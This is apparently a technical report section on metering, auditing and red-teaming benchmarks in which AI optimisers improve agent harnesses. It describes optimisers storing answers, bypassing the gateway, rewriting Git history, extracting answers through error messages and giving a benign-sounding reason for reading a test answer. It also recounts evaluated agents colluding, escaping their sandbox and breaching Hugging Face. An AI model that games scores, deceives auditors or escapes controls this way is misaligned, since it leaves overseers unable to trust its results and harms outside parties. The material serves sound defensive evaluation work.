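Spending in AGL-SKILL fits the pattern that late checking would produce. At the $5 budget, the average cost of an optimiser without special guidance exceeded $5 on four of the five benchmarks and reached $6.46, 29% over budget, on a set of spreadsheet-editing tasks. At $10 and $25, every average was below the limit. Tsui and colleagues do not explain the excess. If the proxy let calls in progress finish, the overshoot would depend on how much work was under way, not on the budget, so it would be proportionally largest at the smallest budget. An overshoot that large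 matters in a study that compares results at $5 with results at $10.

The HarnessOpt-Bench paper requires total costs to stay within the budget but does not specify whether the gateway reserves tokens before a request or checks usage afterwards. The outlined protocol checks only what the optimiser has already spent before allowing another request. Taken literally, this could let the last request exceed the budget, though the implementation may be stricter. Anyone reusing it can test this by requesting a large parallel evaluation when little of the budget remains.

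### Spending that the gateway does not see

A gateway records model calls, so it does not record work done without them. In AGL-SKILL, almost every unguided optimiser working on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, replaced the target agent's language model with an ordinary program that chose actions by fixed rules, so the finished agent made no model calls. A budget that counts only money spent on models would have let the optimiser test this agent repeatedly on all 3,553 training games for free. A cap on case runs would still have limited that testing.

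An agent can also bypass the gateway. Lu and colleagues warn that it might run a language model inside its own sandbox or use a leaked provider password. They scan the agent's Python files for forbidden imports and connections and have an auditing agent review each run. A scan can miss an address assembled at run time, so a network block is a stronger defence against leaked passwords. Limiting memory and processor time and providing no graphics processor make a local model less useful.

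An agent with too little budget has a motive to look for such routes. To test their auditor, Lu and colleagues ran eight trials in which the optimiser had no valid password for the target agent's model, which amounts to a budget of zero. Seven trials produced clear rule violations. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that operators should watch more closely when they tighten a cap.

Stored results also reduce the measured cost. A candidate that saves its answers to the development questions can return them in the next evaluation without calling the model. Deleting the sandbox after each case removes answers saved there, but the optimiser can also write them into the harness. Providers also keep caches and charge less for input they have processed recently. If two optimisers share a provider account, the second may pay less for the same prompt because the first has already sent it. An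 operator can avoid this by counting cached tokens at the full rate or using a separate account for each run.

A meter cannot record work done before the run. Tsui and colleagues gave some optimisers a written guide to improving agents, which they had developed over many iterations with Claude and Codex. None of that work counted towards the $5, $10 or $25 limits. The guide brought no consistent benefit, but a better one could give an optimiser an advantage that its recorded spending would not reflect.

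Repeated runs raise the same problem, since a team that runs an optimiser five times and keeps the best result has spent the budget five times. Zhao and colleagues account for this in their measure. They divide a total budget by the average amount a run uses to get the number of runs allowed, then select one result without looking at the held-out cases. They then estimate the selected harness's improvement at the fifth percentile, which represents an unlucky outcome.

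The meter only partly covers tools that the model's provider hosts. The request passes through the gateway, but a web search or a program run on the provider's machines may involve work that the token count does not reflect. An operator who permits such tools has to cap their use separately, as Lu and colleagues do with a search quota.

### Charging for crashes and retries

An operator must also decide whether failed attempts count against the optimiser's budget. In VeRO's Terminal-Bench study, 41 of the original agent's 89 attempts ended in a crash or a timeout. Eleven of these came from one error in the agent's code, which sometimes received a tool request in an unexpected form. Two of the three optimisers used records of the failures to find and correct this error. If failures had been exempt, nearly half of the optimiser's first full evaluation would not have counted against its budget,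 although those attempts used tokens and gave it information.

A candidate could also easily exploit failures that aren't charged, by processing a question, writing what it had learned to its trace and then crashing on purpose. The server should charge in full for any failure that the candidate could have caused. HarnessOpt-Bench scores timeouts as zero, and Zhao and colleagues also give zero for crashes, repeated tool calls and attempts that exceed their limits.

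When the server repeats a case because the provider was unavailable, according to the gateway's records, it should not count the failed case run or its tokens against the candidate's limits. The right treatment is less clear when the provider refuses a request because of too many simultaneous requests, since a candidate that sends fifty at once may have caused the refusal. Zhao and colleagues exclude whole runs that they attribute to infrastructure failure, so the number of runs per method varies, up to 16. This is harmless if such failures affect all methods equally, but it would bias the results in favor of a method whose agents overload the service more often.

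The operator should also distinguish a candidate's own retries from the gateway's. Retry policy is one of eight harness features that Ursekar and colleagues tracked as optimisers changed them, so a candidate's own retries are part of the design under test and should count against the budget. When the gateway resends a request after losing its connection to the provider, the candidate did not choose to retry and should be charged only once. Many software libraries also retry automatically, so the operator needs to know which component is retrying, or one brief fault can lead to several charges.

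Some providers send text as the model generates it and report the token count only at the end, so a candidate that disconnects just before the end might receive almost the whole answer without a recorded charge. To prevent this, the gateway can keep reading until the report arrives, or charge the full reserved amount if it never does.

Optimisers often plan badly for reaching a limit. Lu and colleagues found that agents rarely checked how much time remained, and Claude Opus 4.6 used up its time in 13 of 15 runs. Some of the programs the agents wrote held all their answers in memory until the end, so they had submitted nothing when the time limit for the final test expired, and they scored zero. An operator can reduce such losses by showing the optimiser its remaining budget and by having the server collect each answer as soon as the candidate produces it.

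## Preserving candidate versions and auditing them

The gateway's log records the resources a search used, but an auditor also needs to see what the optimiser built. Suppose the firm with the archive of contracts publishes its test score of 0.55. A customer might ask whether the nominated program produced that score, or whether the optimiser had tried storing answers in an earlier version. The firm can answer only if it kept every version and knows which one produced each score.

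### What to keep

| Record for each candidate | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code | Compare candidates and search for stored answers |
| Locked dependencies (the exact version of every software package) | Rebuild the same program later |
| Parent version | Find out what each edit changed |
| Evaluation requests | Check the budget and see which cases the optimiser chose to measure |
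| Score of each case | Recompute the averages and notice dropped cases |
| Traces and model calls | Follow how the candidate reached its answers |
| Times, from the server's clock | Establish what the optimiser had seen before it made an edit |

The server should save a separate entry for each evaluation, even when the optimiser measures the same candidate twice. The firm's optimiser measured its second candidate twice and got 0.57, then 0.53. If the database kept only one score per version, an auditor might see the 0.57 and never learn of the 0.53.

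Traces of the final test contain the test questions, so the operator has to keep the archive away from later optimisers as carefully as the test partition.

### VeRO's commits and experiment database

In VeRO, the target agent's code is in a repository managed by Git, a version-control program. Ursekar and colleagues added a hook to the optimiser's file-writing tools that automatically makes a commit, or saved version, whenever the optimiser writes a file. Another tool lets the optimiser go back to an earlier version without deleting the later ones, so abandoned ideas stay in the history.

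VeRO also uses Git worktrees, which are separate working folders attached to one repository. Each can hold a different commit, so the evaluator can run one version while the optimiser edits another, or run several at once. Worktrees share the repository's history, so a second worktree is not a backup.

An evaluation request specifies a commit and a set of cases. The evaluator retrieves and runs that commit, then stores the score and any error for each case, the target agent's traces, and the overall statistics in an experiment database. This links every score to a version at the time of measurement. Each version includes a lockfile that lists the exact packages it needs.

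The optimiser normally reads the database through a viewing tool. In one Terminal-Bench run, Ursekar and colleagues instead copied the traces and task data into the optimiser's working directory as files. An auditor should then use the database rather than these copies, because the optimiser may be able to edit files in its own directory.

The history is useful even when nobody suspects cheating, because it can help explain the final score. In one VeRO run, a new version of a simple research agent gained 5.75 percentage points on GAIA but lost 17.8 on SimpleQA. The probable cause, visible in the commit, was an elaborate verification tool that helped with multi-step questions but got in the way of simple ones. In the Terminal-Bench study, the one optimiser that did not fix the error behind 11 of the crashes had the best final score. Its commits show that it added a check for malformed tool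 requests in three places but missed the function where the agent was crashing, and that its improvement came from other changes.

HarnessOpt-Bench builds on the same structure. The optimiser must commit a candidate before evaluating or nominating it, so the record includes the optimiser's final choice. The gateway's log adds the model calls behind each score. Ursekar and colleagues used the optimisers' traces and the evaluator's own list of evaluations to calculate their figures on how optimisers search. Other researchers can repeat those calculations from the released files without paying for a new search. Ursekar and colleagues also measure the seed again whenever its commit changes, to avoid comparisons with an outdated baseline.

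### Why a Git history needs an outside copy

The HarnessOpt-Bench paper calls its commits immutable, and the VeRO paper says the same of the sequence of changes. In Git, both are immutable only in a limited sense that depends on content hashes. A hash function turns any file into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, it is infeasible to find two different files with the same hash.

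Git builds a version's name from hashes in three steps.

1. It computes a hash of each file's contents.
2. It lists the names and hashes of the files in each directory, and computes a hash of that list.
3. It writes a commit containing the hash of the top directory, the name of the parent commit, the author, the date and a message. The hash of the commit is its name.

A commit's name depends on all of its code and, through its parent, on everything that came before. Changing an old version therefore changes its name and the names of all the versions that follow it.

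But anyone who controls the repository can replace its history with a different one. Suppose the firm's optimiser makes commits A, B, C and D, and B contains a table of answers. The optimiser can recreate C and D on top of A, point the repository at the new D, and delete the old commits. The new D may contain exactly the same code as the old one. The new commits have different hashes from the old ones, but an auditor who sees only the new history will find that every hash is correct. The dates won't reveal the change either, because Git accepts whatever date the committer supplies.

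To detect this, the operator needs a record that the optimiser cannot alter. If the firm's server had saved the hash of the old D, the auditor would find no commit with that hash and know that somebody had rewritten the history. A full copy of the repository would also let the auditor recover what B contained, which is impossible from the hash alone. Since a harness may be only a few hundred lines of text, there is little reason to save only the hash. A hash on its own is more useful when the code is confidential, because the firm can give the hash to an outsider now and reveal the code later.

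The evaluation server is well placed to keep the copy, since it has to receive a candidate's code before running it. It can save every version it evaluates and fetch any other new commits at the same time. It will still miss any commit that the optimiser makes and erases between two requests. Optimisers often make only a handful of requests, so the time between them can be long. The server should therefore also fetch new commits at regular intervals.

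It is unclear how far the published systems meet this standard. The HarnessOpt-Bench paper does not specify whether the repository that preserves the commits is outside the optimiser's sandbox. VeRO's own optimiser can change the repository only through VeRO's tools, which keep old commits. Ursekar and colleagues also tested Claude Code, which has a general command line, but they do not report whether it could have changed the repository's stored history directly.

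### Logs built as hash trees

The operator of a benchmark with many candidate versions may need to prove to an outsider that a particular version is in the log without handing over the whole log, and a hash tree makes that proof short.

Suppose a log has eight candidates. The log's keeper computes a hash of each, joins the hashes in neighbouring pairs, and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating this step gives two hashes, then one, called the root. To prove that candidate 3 is in the log, the keeper supplies three hashes, those of candidate 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. The auditor computes the hash of candidate 3, combines it with the three supplied hashes in order, and checks that the result equals the root. If candidate 3 differed by one character from the version in the log, the result would not match.

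Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,024 (2^10) candidates has 10 levels of pairing, so a proof takes 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with a common 32-byte hash. In a simple chain, where each entry contains the hash of the previous one, proving that the first of 1,024 entries is present could require all 1,023 later entries.

The same structure can show that the keeper has only added entries. If an auditor saved the root when the log had four candidates and it now has eight, the saved root should be the hash of the new tree's left half. The keeper supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor combines the two and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper had removed or altered any of the first four candidates, the roots would not match. Logs of other sizes need a few more hashes, but these proofs also stay short.

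Both proofs depend on the auditor having a genuine root. A dishonest keeper could run two logs and give different roots to different people, so auditors have to compare roots or get them from a public place. A signature from secure hardware can also tie a root to known logging code. A proof that one candidate is in the log doesn't show that all of them are, because omitting a version leaves no gap in the log. It is safest for the server to log each candidate before evaluating it, so that no version can get a score without an entry.

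An operator does not need a hash tree for a single search. VeRO's three Terminal-Bench runs produced 7, 11 and 15 commits, and an auditor could copy each repository. A hash tree becomes worthwhile when a benchmark holds thousands of candidates from competing teams, and each team wants proof that its own entry is included but may not see the other teams' code.

### Edits made through a shell

VeRO's hook responds to the optimiser's tools, so whether it misses changes made with shell commands depends on the optimiser.

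VeRO's own optimiser has a shell tool limited to a few commands for finding and listing files, so it has to make ordinary edits with the tools that trigger a commit. The standard version of one permitted command, `find`, can also delete files or run other programs. The paper does not mention whether VeRO blocks those options.

Claude Code kept its own editing tools and command line when Ursekar and colleagues connected it to VeRO. They write that file modifications trigger commits whichever tools an optimiser uses. However, their more detailed description mentions a hook on file writes, and it is unclear whether changing a file with a shell command also triggers a commit. The public README doesn't describe the hook. As a baseline, they also ran Claude Code without VeRO tools or automatic commits.

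A missed shell edit should not lead VeRO to score unrecorded code, because its evaluator runs a named commit rather than the optimiser's current files. However, Git leaves untracked files in place when it switches a folder to another version, so an evaluator that reused a folder could run a candidate beside a data file that appears in no commit. A later automatic commit might also include the missed edit and so record it at the wrong time. The bigger problem is that the history omits work that never needed a commit. For example, an optimiser could write a script in the shell, use it to search for answers and delete it without leaving a trace there.

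HarnessOpt-Bench's results suggest that shell edits can also distort an analysis. For each configuration, Ursekar and colleagues report the share of eight harness features that the optimiser touched during its search. On GAIA, the share is 0.00 for all five models that worked through mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding harness, although the resulting agents scored between 0.16 and 0.36. The GAIA seed does not work, so the optimisers must have edited it to get these scores. Ursekar and colleagues do not explain the zeros. Since mini-swe-agent does everything through shell commands, the analysis may have recognised only edits made with dedicated file tools. That may not be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 with a different coding harness, Goose, also has a share of 0.00 and an average score of 0.24.

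Comparing the saved commits would have found these edits however the optimisers made them. For the same reason, a server that saves the workspace at intervals gives a more dependable record than a hook attached to particular tools.

### Carrying out the audit

An audit of one run can proceed in this order.

1. Compare the repository with the outside copy or the recorded hashes, to find out whether anyone has removed versions.
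2. Match every reported score to an evaluation, and every evaluation to a commit.
3. Compare each version with its parent, and the nominated version with the seed.
4. Search the code and any accompanying files for stored answers.
5. Run the nominated version again, in a sandbox, and compare the scores.

For the second step, the auditor should recompute each average from individual case results and check the number of case runs against the gateway's log. The published score should come from the final test of the nominated commit. A validation score would probably be too high, because in most HarnessOpt-Bench runs the nominated candidate's test score was lower than the best validation score the optimiser had seen.

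The third step can change how a result looks. One HarnessOpt-Bench configuration explored three quarters of the eight harness features and made seven edits, then nominated the original seed. Comparing the seed with the nominated version would reveal no difference, but the full history shows that the optimiser tried several ideas and kept none. Whether that was good judgement depends on those versions' scores, which are also in the record.

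Matching commits also helps readers avoid mistaking noise in such a run's gain for a real change. The server tests the nominated seed again and compares the new score with the earlier baseline, so the gain is rarely exactly zero. On OfficeQA, the seed's baseline of 0.341 has a standard error of 0.023, so two such measurements would typically differ by about 0.03. That difference would appear as a gain or loss of about 0.05, even though the program had not changed.

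The form of a stored answer depends on the task. Lu and colleagues tell their auditing agent to look for lists of whole numbers in a mathematics agent, ready-made patches in a software-repair agent, and sequences of commands in a terminal agent. They also mention answers stored in comments or accompanying data files, or disguised by a standard text encoding. A plain text search works well for distinctive answers. In the firm's case, an auditor could search the harness for a contract value such as 48,250, but a search for "yes" would be useless.

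Because an optimiser can disguise text in many ways, the auditor should also test how the candidate behaves. The firm could copy its archive, change the end dates of twenty contracts in the copy, and ask the candidate about them. A candidate that reads the documents will give the new dates, while one with stored answers will give the old ones.

Rerunning a version rarely gives exactly the same score, so the auditor has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. HarnessOpt-Bench's resolution band is too strict because Ursekar and colleagues derive it from the median difference between two scores of the same candidate, and half of all honest repetitions differ by more than the median. If the differences follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within about 2.9 times the median. On OfficeQA, where the band is 0.045, an auditor should therefore expect honest differences in gain of up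 to about 0.13. Detecting a smaller falsification would require other evidence, such as a mismatch between the scores of individual cases and their traces.

A lockfile fixes the package versions but not the language model behind a provider's interface. If the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, the auditor can no longer repeat the run, and the saved model calls are the best remaining evidence.

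### Testing an auditing agent

A long search produces more material than most people will read, so some benchmarks have another agent audit it. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the final program, any files supplied with it, the score, and the logs of the optimiser and the evaluation service. It classifies the run as clean, suspicious or cheating, and cites a file and line for each finding. Lu and colleagues list eight kinds of violation, including stored answers, use of a forbidden model, access to restricted files and repeated guessing.

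The auditor's instructions do not include earlier versions of the program in their list of files. An attack that the optimiser submitted and later deleted, such as the programs GPT-5.3-Codex used to extract answers through error messages, would be visible only in the logs. The auditor also has a shell in the run's directory, and its instructions tell it not to change anything there. An operator should also enforce that rule by giving the auditor a read-only copy to work on.

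Lu and colleagues needed examples of cheating to test the auditor. They first told coding agents to exploit the benchmark, but the agents refused in almost every attempt. They then used the eight runs that had no valid key for the target agent's model. Seven of the optimisers in these runs broke the rules, and the eighth produced a valid program despite lacking a key. The auditor's verdict matched a human annotator's in all eight runs.

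Eight agreements in eight runs are weak evidence that the auditor is reliable. If the runs are independent, an auditor that agrees with a person 63% of the time has a 2.5% chance (0.63⁸) of agreeing on all eight, so the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is about 63%. The data are therefore compatible with an auditor that disagrees with a person on more than a third of runs.

The audit also tested for false alarms less than for missed violations. The human judged that seven of the eight runs contained violations, and the auditor flagged all seven, which gives a lower bound of about 59% on its detection rate. It also correctly cleared the only clean run, but one run gives a lower bound of just 2.5% on the share of clean runs it would clear. An auditor that classified every run as cheating would have agreed with the human on seven of the eight. To show with the same confidence that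 fewer than 5% of clean runs raise a false alarm, Lu and colleagues would need to audit about 72 clean runs without a false alarm.

In Lu and colleagues' main results, the auditor flagged 5 of 117 runs. Even if all five flags were wrong, the false-alarm rate in ordinary use would be only about 4%. The number of missed violations is unknown, because the paper does not report any check of the other 112 runs. If the auditor caught only 59% of violations and all five flags were correct, there would have been eight or nine violations in total.

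The violations in the test may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because an optimiser without a key has to get its answers from somewhere else, and that is conspicuous in the code. A few stored answers among hundreds of lines of working code would be harder to find. Chen and colleagues' study of public scores included a larger check of GPT-5.4, in which misses far outnumbered false alarms. That check is a more realistic guide to the errors a language-model judge makes.

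An operator who audits only high-scoring runs to save effort can miss runs that should be flagged. At least three of the five flagged runs came from GPT-5.3-Codex, and each of these had the lowest score of the model's three runs on the same task. On the mathematics task, the flagged run scored 0.017, while the other two scored 0.250 and 0.383.

An auditing agent is therefore best used to decide which runs a person reads first. To estimate what the agent misses, the operator should also have a person read a random sample of the runs it passed, and should test the agent on runs with planted violations, including subtle ones.

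### Intent, prior knowledge and unrecorded work

Even a perfect record leaves some questions open, such as what the optimiser intended. When Sonnet 4.5 printed a test answer in VeRO's unrestricted run, it wrote that it was checking the dataset's structure. The log preserves the command and the stated reason, but it cannot show whether that reason was true. An operator should write rules about actions, such as opening a test file, so that a verdict doesn't depend on motive.

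An auditor also cannot tell from the history whether the optimiser worked something out or its model had learned it in training. Suppose an optimiser working on a public set of science questions adds a line to the prompt about a rare chemical reaction. The commit records the line and the time. If the fact appeared in a development trace that the optimiser had read, the trace is a likely source. If not, the optimiser may have reasoned its way to the fact, or its model may have memorised the test question in training. Ursekar and colleagues write that detecting memorised answers needs new methods.

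Finally, a record omits anything outside the places being recorded, such as a script in a temporary folder, a program that ran on the model provider's machines or, as with metering, work the optimiser's developers did before the run.

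## Testing the boundary before relying on it

An audit of saved versions can find a violation only after the search has used its budget. An operator can find many of the same weaknesses earlier by first submitting candidates whose correct score is known, and then having an agent attack the benchmark.

### Controls with known scores

Houlamy and colleagues ran four kinds of control candidate on each converted task before admitting it to SplitBench. The task's reference solution had to pass, and a candidate that changed nothing had to fail. Plausible but wrong solutions had to get the same verdict as from the original grader. Candidates that tampered with the grading, for example by reporting that every test had passed, had to fail.

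The firm with the archive of contracts can adapt these controls to a benchmark of harnesses. It could begin with a candidate that gives an empty answer to every question, which should score exactly 0. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends running such a "null agent" on every task, because any task that gives it credit has faulty scoring logic. The firm should also try a candidate that answers every question with a long list of plausible figures. If that candidate scores above 0, the verifier accepts any reply that contains the right figure.

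A reference solution is harder to supply, because no real harness answers every question correctly. The firm can build an artificial one by storing the 100 correct test answers in a candidate, which should then score 1. If it scores 0.96, four questions have a faulty answer key or a verifier that rejects the right answer. The firm should repair those questions before it measures the seed. It should run this control before any optimiser starts, then delete the candidate, because it contains the answer key.

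Another control gives wrong answers but reports success in its output, its log and any file the verifier might read. It should score 0.

The optimiser's side of the boundary needs controls too. A script that nominates the seed unchanged should end with a gain close to 0. A second script should make requests that the server ought to refuse, such as asking for a test score or for a run that would exceed the budget. All these controls should go through the same server, sandboxes and gateway as real candidates, or they will leave parts of the boundary untested.

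### An agent that attacks the benchmark

Controls reveal only weaknesses the operator has thought of. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to look for other weaknesses in three stages.

1. Reconnaissance: the agent reads the benchmark's code, lists the tasks and maps where data under an agent's control reaches the scoring code.
2. Flaw scan: it compares the design with eight known patterns of flaw, using conventional code-scanning tools as well as its own reading. It records each flaw's location, its severity and the tasks it affects.
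3. Exploit construction: it writes an attack, runs it and revises it, aiming for the highest score it can get without solving any task.

The attack has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Otherwise it would not show what a model under test could do. Running the attack also checks the agent's findings. It is hard to judge from a description whether a flaw matters, but a perfect score without any work shows that it does.

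Wang and colleagues derived the eight patterns from earlier incidents, then turned them into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups. The seventh group covers a hostile review of the scoring code and a trial attack on the whole system before release.

| Pattern | Flaw | A remedy from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment | Run the evaluation code outside the agent's container |
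| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Keep answers and scoring criteria out of the agent's files |
| Remote code execution | The evaluator runs text from the agent as code | Treat the text as data and check its format |
| Prompt injection of a judge | A language-model judge follows instructions in the agent's text | Mark off the agent's text and cross-check the judge with fixed rules |
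| Weak string matching | A loose comparison accepts wrong answers | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scoring code gives credit without checking the work | Run a null agent on every task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The evaluator believes a report that the agent could have written | Check that the evaluation scripts are unaltered before running them |
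| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task does not require | Allow connections only to the hosts that the task needs |

BenchJack produced working attacks on all ten benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and MLE-bench. On nine of them, all except AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the attack reached a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. These scores measure what an attacker can do after studying a benchmark's code, so they are not evidence that the models on the public leaderboards earned their scores this way.

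The audits reported 219 distinct flaws, but that total is a poor guide to how exposed a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, and a single flaw that affects every task can help an attacker more than dozens that each affect one. The flaws behind the near-perfect scores were most often isolation failures and reliance on untrusted output.

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original attacks almost stopped working, but a fresh BenchJack audit of the patched versions found that only four of the patches had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks' designs, because a patch closes one route of attack but leaves others open when the agent and the evaluator share an environment.

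Repeated rounds of attack and repair further reduced the share of exploitable tasks on the four benchmarks where the first patch had worked best. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable, and none were on WebArena and OSWorld. But these four benchmarks were chosen because they had already proved repairable, and a result of zero means only that BenchJack's own attacker found no more exploits. Zeng and colleagues found that stronger models could still defeat repairs made with a weaker one. An operator who uses this method should also rerun the reference solution after each patch, because a patch can block every attack by making the verifier reject all solutions, including correct ones.

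### Checking individual runs

BenchJack tests a benchmark, but an agent can still complete a flawed benchmark's tasks honestly. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, agents have to work out which telecom records belong to the same customer. Two agents got full marks, one by working from the records and the other by downloading the published answers and converting them to the required format.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for exposed routes before a run and then checks whether the agent used one. The system models an evaluation as a sequence of phases: setting up, doing the agent's work, handing off that work, computing the outcome, collecting the score, and releasing logs and feedback. Zheng and colleagues identified seven conditions that must hold for a score to be sound, which they call integrity dimensions. They also measured how far standard protections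 would have blocked the exploits they studied. The last column gives the results for the most effective protection, a separate environment for the verifier.

| Integrity dimension | Condition | Effect of a separate verifier environment |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected material | Removes 82–95% of exposures across the first four dimensions |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the evaluator | As above |
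| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the evaluator | As above |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted evaluator | As above |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or malformed output never counts as success | None |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected to later runs | Some |
| Semantic adequacy | The accepted result means what the benchmark intends | None |

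Smaller measures also helped. Hiding the verifier's files gave most of the benefit on the first dimension, and running the agent as an unprivileged user removed about half of the exposures on the first two. Blocking the network removed only 2%, because most exploits in the collection were local. That figure depends on the tasks, so it does not justify leaving the network open.

BenchShield's verdicts depend on its trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold. These include the evaluation host, its operating system and container software, and BenchShield's own recorder and checking programs. The agent and its workspace are outside this base, as are the language models used to judge whether, for example, a downloaded file contained answers. These models can flag a run but cannot alter the recorded events. Zheng and colleagues also verified the logic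 of the life cycle with a formal model checker, but this does not show that a real container enforces it.

BenchShield assigns each run one of four verdicts: no violation found, an exploit route exposed but apparently not used, a violation by the agent, or inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues tested it on exploits that human annotators had identified in public agent runs. Before any run, five passes over the task files together found the complete route for 77% to 100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark. BenchJack, which they ran without its exploit stage, found 23% to 94%. A single BenchShield pass found fewer, averaging 66% for Terminal-Bench 3.

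The check of individual runs covered 144 cases.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest run, no route exposed | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run, route exposed | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The reported accuracy of 96% excludes the 18 inconclusive cases. Counting them as failures lowers it to 84%. BenchShield never classified an exploit as free of violations, but it wrongly reported violations in 3 of the 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks. A language model given only the agent's transcript, without the evidence from the host, was right in 36% of cases. The exploits were recordings of past runs, whose agents had no reason to evade BenchShield. An optimiser with information about the checks might be better at evading them.

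BenchShield also treats all agents in a run as one untrusted party unless the operator specifies separate roles. This is a gap for a benchmark of optimisers, because a candidate has to receive test questions that the optimiser must never see. The most important leak in such a benchmark is therefore from the candidate to the optimiser, both of which are untrusted. Zheng and colleagues state that BenchShield's guarantees do not cover secrets between roles.

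Both systems also work mainly from the benchmark's own files. BenchShield missed one exploit in which an agent escaped through the sandbox's management software, because no task file mentioned that software. Task files also wouldn't mention most services that a benchmark shares with the operator's other work.

### Canary values and attack budgets

An operator can also set traps to detect agents that cross the boundary by an unknown route. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on security benchmarks, recommends canary values, which are random values hidden in places that an honest solver has no reason to read. If an agent reproduces one, it has reached something off limits, and the operator should not trust its score.

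The firm could add an invented contract worth 61,874 to its answer key and never ask about it. If that figure appears in a harness, somebody has probably read the key. A different figure in each stored copy would show which copy leaked. A long random string is better evidence, because a five-digit number can turn up by chance, but an agent can more easily recognise the string and leave it out.

A canary can also detect leaks between runs. The firm could add one unscored question to the test partition and reword it for every run. The candidate legitimately receives the question in the final test, but if the same wording appears in a later optimiser's work, an earlier candidate has carried test questions out of its sandbox.

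A canary's absence from an agent's output is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the agent may read the answers without repeating the planted value. It may also infer answers from scores or exploit a loose verifier without reading the hidden files.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also suggest measuring security by how much an attack costs. The operator has agents attack the environment and treats it as effectively secure if they have not broken it after spending, for example, $10,000. If an agent can solve the tasks for less than that, solving them is probably cheaper than cheating, and the scores are more likely to reflect ability. Abdelnabi and colleagues stress that this is not a guarantee.

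If the operator pays for 20 independent attacks at $500 each and all of them fail, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that such an attack succeeds less than about 14% of the time. Bringing that limit below 1% would take 299 failed attacks, at a cost of about $150,000. These limits are pessimistic because most optimisers will not put all their effort into attacking. But attempts stopped by the attacking model's own safeguards, as happened in the attacks on SplitBench, should not count as failed attacks. The result also goes out of date when a better model can mount the same attack for less money.

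Setting an attack budget also means assuming that each attacker works alone and has an honest way to complete the task. Neither assumption held in OpenAI's evaluations in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how agents under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products to measure the models' full ability.

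The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access. They used shared credentials to install software from OpenAI's package mirror, which stored copies of public packages. The mirror could reach the internet, and agents could find what other agents had written to it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs leave notes for one another on the mirror, using only their ordinary credentials |
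| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through a flaw in the mirror; around this time, an internal team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the mirror. After an alert, responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The mirror fails under the agents' activity. OpenAI takes it offline, withdraws the shared credentials from new work, blocks the known flaws and resumes its cyber evaluations |
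| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange notes and again reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own infrastructure leads it to connect its agents with the attack, and it stops the evaluation |

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small share of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched.

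The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings that proved success, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a string obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check. METR's account is more specific because it draws on the agents' recorded reasoning. But its investigators had only six days on site and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information.

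Whichever account is right, broken tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 make up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. When a task has no solution, an agent can only score by attacking the environment, however much effort that takes. The reference-solution control therefore protects the boundary as well as the score, because it identifies impossible tasks before an agent works on them for days.

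Working together, the agents also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to give the others information about the scorer. Spending an attack budget on agents working separately would not have measured what they could do together.

An internal OpenAI prototype, trained for persistence and collaboration and given a hacking task, carried out most of the attack. An agent improving a harness for answering questions about documents is much less likely to behave this way. But the weakness the prototype exploited is common, because many benchmarks give their sandboxes access to a shared server.

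### Shared services, messages between runs and live monitoring

A list of permitted destinations could not have prevented the incident, because the agents went through a permitted one. Houlamy and colleagues therefore treat misuse of an allowed service as a separate class of attack, and SplitBench does not prevent it either. The safest course is to remove the service. An operator can install the necessary packages in the sandbox's image beforehand, so that no run needs a mirror. If a run does need one, it can have its own copy, with a fixed set of packages, no internet connection and no data kept after the run.

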